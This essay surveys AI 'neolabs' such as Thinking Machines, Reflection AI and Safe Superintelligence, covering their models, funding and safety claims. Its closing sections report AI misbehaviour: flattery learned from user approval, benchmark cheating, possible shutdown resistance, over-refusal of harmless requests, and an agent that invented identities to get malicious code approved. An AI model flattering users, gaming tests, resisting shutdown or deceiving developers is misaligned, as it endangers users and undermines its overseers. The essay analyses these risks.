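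Thinking Machines demonstrated the process by having Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, including a test that gave an answer 10 points if it contained no "e" and 0 if it did. Training took 96 steps, and the whole job took about 27 minutes. This is good evidence that Tinker is easy to use, but weaker evidence of the result's quality, because a blank answer would also have scored 10.

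Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reports that researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley had used Tinker by late 2025. The lab probably has business customers too, since universities alone are unlikely to account for its revenue of more than $100 million a year.

Inkling came out on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and it accepts images and sound as well as text. The lab compared it with other models available at the time. All scores are percentages:

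| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, open) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions, text only | 29.7 | 26.6 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: repairing software | 54.3 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 63.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified: short factual questions | 43.9 | 32.4 | 38.1 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
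| IFBench: following instructions | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 72.7 |

Inkling beat Nvidia's model on every test here except the last, but was well behind GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on the expert questions, software repairs and command-line tasks. Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. The lab's comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot released the same month.

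Raschka's method gives a rough idea of the delay. Inkling scored 77.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, an older programming test, about eight months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent in November 2025. Raschka warns that small differences between these scores are hard to interpret, because some come from outside reports and Inkling's Terminal-Bench score comes from the lab's own testing software. The 19-point gap between Inkling and GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

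Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the lab is concentrating on customisation for now and never meant to win on test scores. That strategy makes sense for a company that sells fine-tuning. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) notes that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, so other companies can run it without paying Thinking Machines. But customers of Tinker, the lab's fine-tuning service, can choose other open models, and a better starting model will often give a better result. The lab therefore needs Inkling to be especially easy to adapt, which the published scores don't measure.

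Inkling also builds on competitors' models. It divides work among its parameters largely as DeepSeek-V3 does. Before the main reinforcement learning, the lab trained it on text generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. This stage took a small fraction of the compute, but it helps explain how a new lab could produce a respectable model in 17 months.

By the rule of thumb in the first section, Inkling's initial training on 45 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations:

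6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

At October's rental price for H100s, that would cost about $21 million, roughly 1 percent of the lab's seed round. The actual cost was certainly higher, because this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments and salaries.

On safety, Inkling scored 78 percent on a test of refusing requests about weapons and violence, compared with 36 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96 percent for Claude Fable 5. But Claude answered only 55 percent of similar-looking harmless requests, while Inkling answered 96 percent. In Inkling's model card, which describes the model and its risks, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities" on tests related to loss of human control. The lab also admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play. Willison found the card much shorter than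 he expects from an American lab, and the document on training data even shorter.

Inkling-Small, which the lab previewed on the same day, uses 12 billion parameters per token and nearly matches the larger model on many tests. But it scored much lower on the factual questions, with 21 percent to Inkling's 44 percent. The lab has since published Inkling-Small's weights too, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

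### Reflection AI

Reflection AI first aimed to release an open model in early 2026, according to YesPress, but missed that date. Forlini (2026) reported the preview of Beam, its first open model, on 5 October, and the company released the weights on 16 October. By then investors had valued the company at $25 billion.

Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. In Reflection's own tests, it scored about the same as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced in August. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Beam 30 points on its index in October, which put it tenth among open-weight models. It then changed the scale, and Beam's score became 18. On the same scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 or 47 in late November, according to FutureSearch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's reasoning as "frontier level", which is hard to reconcile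 with such a large gap in scores.

Reflection's better argument is that a model with a higher price per token can cost less to use if it needs fewer tokens. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) gives the example of a model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which comes to 3 cents per fix. A model priced at $2 per million that needs only 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents per fix.

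To make Beam brief, Reflection penalised it for unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. In simplified form:

reward = 1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0, minus c × tokens used

Antonoglou told Marshall that a model naively penalized for using tokens "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an attempt uses 10,000 tokens, for a penalty of 0.3. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it does better by giving up immediately and getting about 0. At an 80 percent success rate, it averages 0.5, so it does better by trying. Reflection solved this with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so that the model became good at the tasks as well as brief.

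The run used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours. At the November price of a B200, a slightly older chip, this would cost about $67 million. Using the same rule of thumb as for Inkling, I estimate that Beam's initial training cost only about $6 million.

 Long contracts may be cheaper than these prices, but reinforcement learning clearly took most of the money.

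It is still uncertain whether Beam costs less per task. Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested that it was among the most token-efficient open models at its level. But Reflection left DeepSeek, whose models have a reputation for efficiency, out of its published comparison. Reflection also had no price at launch for its own hosted service, which was free during a public test, so buyers could not work out what a task would cost there once Reflection began charging.

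In safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. This balance differs from Inkling's, but the two labs used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

Reflection's best-known customer is the US Department of Energy. On 22 May 2026 the company announced a memorandum of understanding to provide the basic AI layer for the department's 17 national laboratories, according to MeriTalk. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department will get models it can adapt to its own data, and Reflection will use the department's computing power as the projects begin.

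Reflection had no public model when it signed, so the agreement is stronger evidence of the government's interest in an American supplier than of Beam's usefulness to scientists. The agreement isn't exclusive. In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that it would develop Genesis-Science-1, the first of its own open-weight science models, with another company, Arcee.

FutureSearch points out that none of Reflection's government agreements has a published price. Its median forecast for the company's revenue at the end of 2027 is $35 million a year, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. Reflection pays about $150 million a month to rent chips from SpaceX, so a year's revenue at the top of that range would cover less than three months' rent. The company is already training a larger model. In November it gave approved partners access to Laser, a tool that searches for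 security weaknesses by attacking a customer's systems.

### World Labs

World Labs first showed its technology in December 2024, in a demonstration that turned a single picture into a scene viewers could move around in. Marble, its first commercial product, followed in November 2025. Marble builds a 3D world from text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout. Users can edit the world, extend it and export it to other software, such as a game engine. Marble launched with a free version and subscriptions starting at $20 a month.

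Language-model rankings don't apply to Marble, so a closer comparison is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind had shown three months earlier. Genie 3 generates a world as video while the user moves through it, so things can happen in it, but the world lasts only a few minutes. Marble's worlds are mostly static, but they stay the same when the user looks away and comes back, and a designer can save them as files. That is probably more useful for film sets and game backgrounds.

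Joshi and colleagues, whose firm owns shares in World Labs, call it a leader in its category. Neither they nor World Labs has given sales figures. Marble shows that the lab can turn its research into a working product, but not that many people will pay for it.

### Accelerated Understanding

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor, and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an engineer, presented their company's first model on 25 August 2026. According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters story, the model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what the leading language models usually accept. The couple had earlier discussed leading Project Prometheus, whose offer included a 35 percent stake, but kept their own company.

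The model predicts physical events instead of text. It uses neural operators, which learn to compute one physical state from another, such as tomorrow's temperature at every point in a region from today's. According to Summify's summary of an interview with the founders, the model works with three dimensions of space plus time and has up to a trillion parameters.

The comparison with language models is a bit misleading because a token of text is very different from a measurement at one point in space. A cube with 1,000 points along each side, measured at 5,000 moments, already contains five trillion values. Physicists are used to data on this scale. In 2024, a conventional simulation of turbulence on the Frontier supercomputer used 35 trillion grid points.

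Handling so much data in one AI model is still an engineering achievement. At two bytes per value, the input alone takes 10 terabytes, more than 50 times the memory of a B200 chip, so the company had to divide each example among many chips. But the founders' headline figure describes only the size of the input. A customer designing a chip would need to know how closely the model's predicted temperatures match measurements, and how much time the model saves over ordinary simulation software.

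Neural operators have worked well in at least one field, weather forecasting. At Nvidia, Anandkumar's team used them to produce forecasts much faster than conventional methods and about as accurately. But weather models can train on decades of detailed global records. The company also wants to sell the model for chip design, robotics and energy exploration, where comparable data is much harder to get.

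## What is known about Safe Superintelligence Inc.?

Safe Superintelligence publishes so little that outsiders know it mainly from a one-page website, a few company statements, interviews with its founder Ilya Sutskever, and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources.

### The break with OpenAI

In November 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, voted with three other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He left OpenAI in May 2024.

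Sutskever's motives are less certain than these events. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), from the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes an ideological clash between Sutskever, who wanted a cautious non-profit, and Altman, who wanted a profitable company. The Wikipedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc* links the vote to concerns about communication and trust, and adds that Sutskever and others thought OpenAI was neglecting safety for commercial opportunities. This more mixed account is probably closer to the truth, because the board publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour but never of building unsafe AI.

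Sutskever announced his new company with two co-founders on 19 June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Levy had worked with him at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross had been an AI executive at Apple. The company's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, calls it a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning it would not sell weaker systems along the way. The founders planned to improve the AI's abilities as fast as possible while making sure safety "always remains ahead".

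They did not explain how they would tell whether safety was ahead. They also wrote that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure, but did not describe it. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how the lab would make money. Sutskever said it was concentrating on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself".

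### Money and people

| When | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel | The lab announced the round |
| Early 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks | Press reports; Sutskever later mentioned the valuation himself |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia | Press reports; the companies announced the deal without a sum |

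The details of the first round come from *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, and the details of the second come from Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*. If the valuations include the new money, investors received 20 percent of the company for the first $1 billion and about 6 percent for the next $2 billion. The Wall Street Journal put the 2025 valuation at about $30 billion, which would fit a valuation that excludes the new $2 billion. On that reading, the first investors' shares rose sixfold in about half a year, while the lab published nothing.

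Sources disagree on how much the lab has raised in total. The Economist's figure, which Business Standard relayed, is $8 billion including Nvidia's $5 billion. But 智东西 quotes PitchBook as saying that the lab had already raised $7 billion before Nvidia's deal, which would bring the total to $12 billion:

- The Economist: $3 billion + $5 billion = $8 billion
- PitchBook, as quoted: $7 billion + $5 billion = $12 billion

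The lower total has better support. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the lab had raised $3 billion, which equals the first two rounds combined. For PitchBook's figure to be right, the lab would have had to raise another $4 billion in the following eight months without anyone reporting it. That is possible, since the lab never announced the 2025 round either. A simpler explanation is that the $7 billion already includes some or all of Nvidia's money. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also cites PitchBook for "more than $7 billion" and lists Nvidia among the backers, but doesn't make clear whether that total includes the new investment.

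Gross, who was chief executive, left in June 2025 and joined Meta's new superintelligence group. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Patel asked Sutskever why the chief executive would leave if the lab was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said he refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and gained a lot of cash in the near term. No one else from the lab went to Meta.

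That is only one side's account, but it is supported by the fact that SSI lost only one person to Meta. If its researchers had stopped believing in the work, more of them would probably have left for Meta. Thinking Machines, by comparison, had lost nine members of its founding group by April 2026. Still, Gross had seen SSI's research, and he preferred Meta's offer to waiting for his shares to gain value.

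Even the number of employees is uncertain. The Wikipedia article gives 50 for July 2025, and Globes gives more than 50 for August 2026, while 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed the lab as their employer. Staff at a secretive company may well keep its name off their profiles, so 50 is the better guess. With 50 employees, the lab's $32 billion valuation comes to about $640 million per employee, more than twice the figure for Flapping Airplanes in October.

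### Nvidia's investment

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence announced a long-term partnership (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia made what the companies call a "substantial" investment and gave the lab access to its Vera Rubin systems. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware. They expect the lab's compute to grow "by an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which the lab says it plans to "10x our compute in the next 12 months", or by July 2027.

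The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Without a valuation, outsiders can't work out what share of the company Nvidia bought. The investment would give it about 14 percent at the 2025 valuation of $32 billion (5 ÷ 37), or about 7 percent if the valuation had doubled to $64 billion (5 ÷ 69). Nvidia already owned some shares, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, an April 2025 report that relied on one unnamed person.

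The lab hasn't disclosed how much compute it had before the deal, so the starting point for the tenfold increase is unknown. At the B200 price in late November, Nvidia's $5 billion would rent about 60,000 B200 chips for a year. If the lab spent all of that money on one year of the enlarged supply, it would previously have had the equivalent of about 6,000. This rough estimate could be far off, because Vera Rubin chips are faster and cost more, and because the lab has other money and may spread its spending over several years. Even 6,000 B200s could finish the example training run from the first section in less than five weeks. With ten times as much compute, the lab could train a model with about three times as many parameters on about three times as much data, if its method follows the usual rule of thumb.

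*Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, an article in The Decoder, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the lab relied mainly on Google's chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), before Nvidia invested. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also a shareholder, so the lab has taken money from both of its chip suppliers. The announcement leaves open whether the lab will keep using TPUs alongside Nvidia's systems.

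Nvidia says it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access" to the lab's research. This is the best public evidence that the research has some substance, because Nvidia's engineers can judge it and the company was risking a large sum. But Nvidia also won a famous customer from Google, and a chip seller has less need to be skeptical than a venture fund does. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had also credited the lab with significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions no milestones, only "a new research direction" and Sutskever's past achievements.

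Sutskever said that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up". Eight months earlier, he had argued to Patel that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, was trained on two chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. He also thought the lab's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and much of their staff's time on product features.

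Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that OpenAI has to divide that compute among many projects. If he meant what he said, he would ask for ten times the compute only after small experiments had worked, so the deal suggests that he thinks they did. He may be right, but a founder announcing a $5 billion investment would very likely say so either way, and the lab has published no results that others could check.

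### What Sutskever thinks models lack

The fullest account of the lab's thinking is the Patel interview, in which Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the examples. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. Yet the same model may do very well on difficult programming tests.

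Sutskever suspects that companies cause part of this gap themselves by choosing reinforcement learning tasks partly to improve results on public tests. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, because that student has some general ability that the first may lack.

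One possible answer is that people learn quickly only because evolution has given them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He remembers recognising cars well enough to drive at five, although he had seen very little of the world. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and their distant ancestors did neither. He concludes that human brains use some better principle of learning. The argument is reasonable but has a gap, since programming might draw on older abilities, such as language and planning, that evolution did shape. Sutskever also said that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

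He said he had many opinions about what the principle might be but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. The lab's central idea is therefore still secret, and anyone who claims to know it is guessing from the parts of the interview where he spoke more freely.

One of those parts was about value functions. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning scores only finished attempts. A value function estimates the chance of success along the way, so the model can learn from the change in that estimate:

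signal = estimated chance of success after a step − estimated chance before it

Suppose a model attempts a proof that will take 100,000 steps. When it chooses an approach, the value function estimates a 50 percent chance of success. After 1,000 steps the model reaches a dead end, and the estimate falls to 10 percent. The signal is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and training can immediately make the model less likely to choose that approach. Without a value function, the model would learn nothing until it had completed the other 99,000 steps. Sutskever gave the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

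Patel pointed out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had found value functions hard to train for long chains of reasoning, where a model may go wrong and then correct itself. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he also said that a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. This implies that value functions would make training faster without fixing poor generalisation.

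Sutskever connected value functions to emotion through a case he had read about. A man with brain damage had lost his feelings. He could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions are a built-in part of the human value function. He argued that their simplicity makes them useful in a very wide range of situations, even if hunger now misleads people who are surrounded by food. He was cautious about the conclusion and thought a language model might learn something equivalent from its training text.

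In July 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutskever said the lab's research focuses on aspects of human brain function that others have overlooked. This could refer equally well to emotions and value functions, the unnamed learning principle, or something he has never mentioned in public.

Sutskever also predicted that the industry's current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Progress has been considerable so far, with language models helping to settle famous mathematical problems within a year of the interview. He expected systems that learn as well as people to arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. Joshi and colleagues expect neolab investors to wait five to seven years, so only the early end of that range would suit those investors.

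### AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can feel, such as people and many animals. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than an AI that cares only about people, because he expects the AI to be sentient too. He argued that people empathize with animals because they understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

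The argument depends on the AI being sentient, which Sutskever asserted without giving reasons. Human empathy for animals is also a discouraging model for how a much more powerful being might treat people, and he admitted that some would find that empathy too weak. Patel objected that if there are eventually trillions of sentient AIs, people will be a tiny minority of the beings that such a system cares about. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one and said it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

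Sutskever links this goal to the lab's technical work through generalisation. An AI has to learn human values from examples and then act on them in situations that no example covered. If it generalises badly, it may behave well in training and badly elsewhere. He suggested that much of what makes alignment difficult may be the same weakness that produces the returning bug. If so, solving one problem might solve a good part of the other, which would explain why the founders wanted to work on safety and capabilities together. But he called questions about what better generalisation would do "unanswerable" for now. A system could also generalise perfectly from a badly chosen goal. Sutskever acknowledged something close to this when he said that people might not like the results if a very powerful AI pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly.

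He also finds it mysterious that evolution managed a similar task. Genes can easily make an animal like the smell of food, because a smell is a chemical that a sensor can detect. It is much harder to see how they make people care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from many clues. Sutskever once considered whether genes mark a fixed place in the brain as important, but he rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions on the other side. An answer could help researchers give an AI a lasting concern for something abstract, but he said he knew of no good hypothesis.

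### The plan to release nothing first

The lab committed to a single product in its founding statement. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked him in November 2025 whether the lab still planned to go straight to superintelligence.

He still saw the attraction of staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was "a lot of value" in releasing the most powerful AI so that people could see its effects. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do makes much less of an impression than seeing an AI do it, and that even most people who work in the field cannot imagine what is coming. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", but he said only that this might affect the company's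 plans.

The change is smaller than it first appears, because Sutskever also said he had always imagined a gradual release, even on the direct route. He compared the product to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little, learns very fast, and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would do much of its learning after its release, rather than starting out able to do every job. In 2025 he reconsidered whether something weaker should come first.

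The lab's official description does not yet reflect his newer views. The Nvidia announcement in July 2026 still called it "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab", with one goal and one product, in almost the same words as the 2024 website. The lab may have kept this wording as a deliberate commitment, or the press office may have copied the old text.

A few weeks later, in early August, the investor Gavin Baker gave a much earlier release date. Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has backed the lab, said on a podcast that the lab planned to launch its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). On 25 August, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had just received access to a model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name its maker. Many readers assumed it was Safe Superintelligence because his firm has invested in the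 lab, but the firm has also backed several others, including Thinking Machines.

The commentator Andrew Curran shared what he called an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes, citing unnamed experts, described a model that updates its parameters while it reads a document. It also quoted an unnamed researcher in Toronto who had tried a model from an unnamed company. Only the experts' opinion links the technology in these accounts to Safe Superintelligence.

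The rumour is more plausible because it fits Sutskever's views. He had told Patel that continual learning was important and that people depend on it. But the interview had been public for nine months, and anyone inventing a story about his first model would have chosen the same feature. Baker's statement is stronger evidence because he named the lab and, as an investor, may have had inside knowledge, though he also stood to gain from the excitement. Globes reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. That pressure could explain a real plan to release something, but also why an investor would want to talk about one.

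The lab did not launch a model in August and had still not released one by early December. It may have delayed the release or given a model only to a few testers, or Baker may have been wrong.

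## Does having no product help a lab build safe superintelligence?

Many chatbots learn partly from users' approval. Suppose a man tells one that he feels better and plans to stop taking his heart medicine. The developer wants the chatbot to warn him, but the training signal records only whether users like the answer. At first, the chatbot agrees with such plans half the time and warns against them half the time. Users approve of 80 percent of the agreeable answers and 50 percent of the warnings:

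- average approval: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 percent
- agreeing, compared with the average: 80 − 65 = +15
- warning, compared with the average: 50 − 65 = −15

Reinforcement learning makes answers that are rated above average more likely, so the chatbot gradually stops giving warnings. The training succeeds by its own measure, as approval rises to 80 percent, but it makes the chatbot more dangerous.

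*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts such flattery as a present-day case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system's aims or actions don't match what people intend. LawZero, the non-profit where Yoshua Bengio leads research, argues in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the same pressure could lead to deception or resistance to being shut down. A system might resist shutdown because staying switched on usually helps it achieve almost any goal.

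A doctor who read the chatbot's answers would quickly notice the problem, but the supervisors of a superintelligent system might not be able to tell a good answer from one that merely pleases them. Researchers call this harder problem superalignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Raises Concerns Over Superalignment* (2026), which quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A lab that promises safe superintelligence is therefore promising something that nobody yet knows how to build.

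### Which labs make it their aim

Business Standard's October article on neolabs described AI that is both capable and aligned as a common research area among them. It named only two, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines, and acknowledged that Thinking Machines has a different objective. Fortune (2026) describes the neolabs' mission as superintelligence, without the word "safe".

The labs' own statements vary more than either account suggests. Safe Superintelligence calls its goal "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". Recursive says it will prioritise safety while taking the "fastest path to superintelligence". AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, lists "controllable and safe" last of four properties it wants its systems to have. Jeff Dean's launch announcement, which Jacobs reproduces in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, doesn't mention safety. The aim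 given below for Ineffable Intelligence is in the words of its investors, Huang and Lin.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Place of safety in it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" | Part of the only goal |
| Recursive | Self-improving superintelligence that automates discovery | A priority along the way |
| Ineffable Intelligence | "First contact with superintelligence" | Not mentioned |
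| Thinking Machines | AI that extends human will and judgment | Users align their own models |
| AMI | AI that understands the real world | One of four properties |
| Discovery Loop | Automated machine learning, science and engineering | Not mentioned |
| LawZero (non-profit) | AI that is safe by design | The whole aim |
| RESI (non-profit) | Methods for making superintelligence safe by design | The whole aim |

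RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to give AI safety exact definitions and provable guarantees like those in cryptography. Neither it nor LawZero sells shares, so neither is a neolab. SSI is therefore the only neolab in the table whose whole mission is safe superintelligence, though Recursive might count as a second on a generous reading. The press claim is a little more accurate if one counts dollars instead of labs, because SSI accounts for about a third of the money on The Economist's list.

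Thinking Machines has a different idea of alignment. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the lab argues that human values differ from person to person, and that a company that sets the values of everyone's AI becomes "a locus of power to be captured". It wants organisations to train their own values into a model's parameters, because written instructions change only the surface of its behaviour. This is a serious answer to whose values an AI should have, but it does little to help the man with the heart medicine, because a model that learns from its owner's approval can also flatter its owner. Customers who can change a model's values can also remove its safeguards, and Thinking Machines admits that the power to shape a model can be used "for ill".

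### The case for staying out of the market

The commercial pressure that SSI wants to avoid is often pressure to meet a deadline. Suppose a company has promised customers a new model by the end of the quarter, and two weeks before the date its testers find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. If the company delays the release by a month, it may lose sales and some customers to a rival, while a lab with no customers would lose only the time.

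Products also affect what a model learns. A company that sells a chatbot has a reason to train on users' approval, the signal that went wrong in the example above, because it needs people to like the product. That approval is also easy to collect. A lab without users has less reason to train on it. This may help more than having no deadlines, but the benefit is only partial. Recursive has no mass-market chatbot, and its system still learned to cheat on benchmarks.

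SSI also wants the same researchers to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems. In a product company, a safety team often receives a model that others have already designed, and can only test it and add restrictions. Researchers who are still choosing a training method can reject one that rewards deception. A product company could work this way too, but a lab with one distant goal has fewer reasons to postpone doing so.

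According to *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, Bengio said that non-profits lack the "misaligned incentive" of companies as they are now structured, which have to persuade people to invest a lot in order to grow fast. This argument favors his non-profit, LawZero, and counts against a neolab with billions of dollars from investors almost as much as against OpenAI.

### Investors and the example of OpenAI

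SSI's investors will eventually want a return, and the pressure for a product that Globes reported in August suggests that some are already impatient. The usual reply is that they knew the lab had no product plan when they invested. They can hardly complain about the lack of a product after two years, and they can't take their money back, but new investors can set new terms when the lab needs more money.

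OpenAI's history is the best evidence available, and each side can use it. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no product and no shareholders, which gave it more protection from the market than any neolab has now. In February 2019, it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it worried about misuse. No customers were waiting for the model, which it released in stages over nine months. If Likomanova is right that ChatGPT then changed OpenAI fundamentally, a lab that wants to stay careful should stay out of the market for as long as it can.

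A lab with no product can still face commercial pressure from the cost of its research. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, 15 months before it sold access to its first model, because its experiments had become too expensive for donors and it needed investors' money. Pressure from customers came later. SSI avoided the problem for two years by running small experiments, but it now plans to use ten times as much compute.

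The history of alignment research is just as mixed. In 2017, when OpenAI was a pure research lab, researchers there and at DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's preferences between pairs of its actions. The method became useful for language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained using requests that paying customers had sent to its earlier models. Bengio and colleagues now say that this family of methods makes misalignment worse, because it rewards a model for its effect on the person judging it.

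LawZero relies on donors instead of investors, and gets much less money. It first raised $30 million, according to The Logic, and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. SSI has raised more than 250 times that first sum. At October's rental price, $30 million would rent about 1,250 H100 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. On 27 July 2026, the day Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, it also donated computing resources to LawZero (LawZero, 2026).

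With so little money, LawZero can't build a competitor to the leading models soon. Its immediate goal is to build a guardrail that other companies can attach to their models. Its staff told The Logic they would still be "opening champagne bottles" if those models became so safe that nobody bought the guardrail. A venture-backed company could not easily welcome the failure of its product.

### The race, secrecy and lack of use

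Critics also object that a new lab with billions of dollars adds a competitor to a race that is already too fast. SSI itself plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible". The fullest reply from a neolab founder is *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, by Recursive co-founder Clune. He says he has lost sleep over the risks for years, but he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and end poverty. He also thinks that people will build self-improving AI whatever he does, and that it is better if people who care about safety take part.

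Inevitability is a weaker reason to build a dangerous technology than it sounds. Even if someone will certainly build it, it matters whether that happens in three years or ten, and another well-funded team probably brings the date closer. Inevitability is also a better reason to work on safety than to build the technology, and LawZero shows that an organization can work mostly on safety. Bengio has publicly asked employees of frontier companies who put safety first to leave. Clune's point that automated methods can find a model's failures and help patch them is a better reason, since someone has to develop those methods.

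A lab that keeps quiet might speed up the AI race less than one that launches a new model every few months, because its rivals see nothing they have to match. But its staff can take what they know elsewhere. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company will hold back further scaling if it has to, but can't solve the problem alone. He wants international coordination to enforce safety standards. A lab whose progress nobody can see would be hard to include in that coordination.

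Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the lab's work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Nearly all the models from both companies showed some sycophancy, the flattery described in the first example. A year later, according to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had invented identities during a permissive security test and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. No known harm resulted. Both findings embarrassed the companies involved, but other developers could learn from them.

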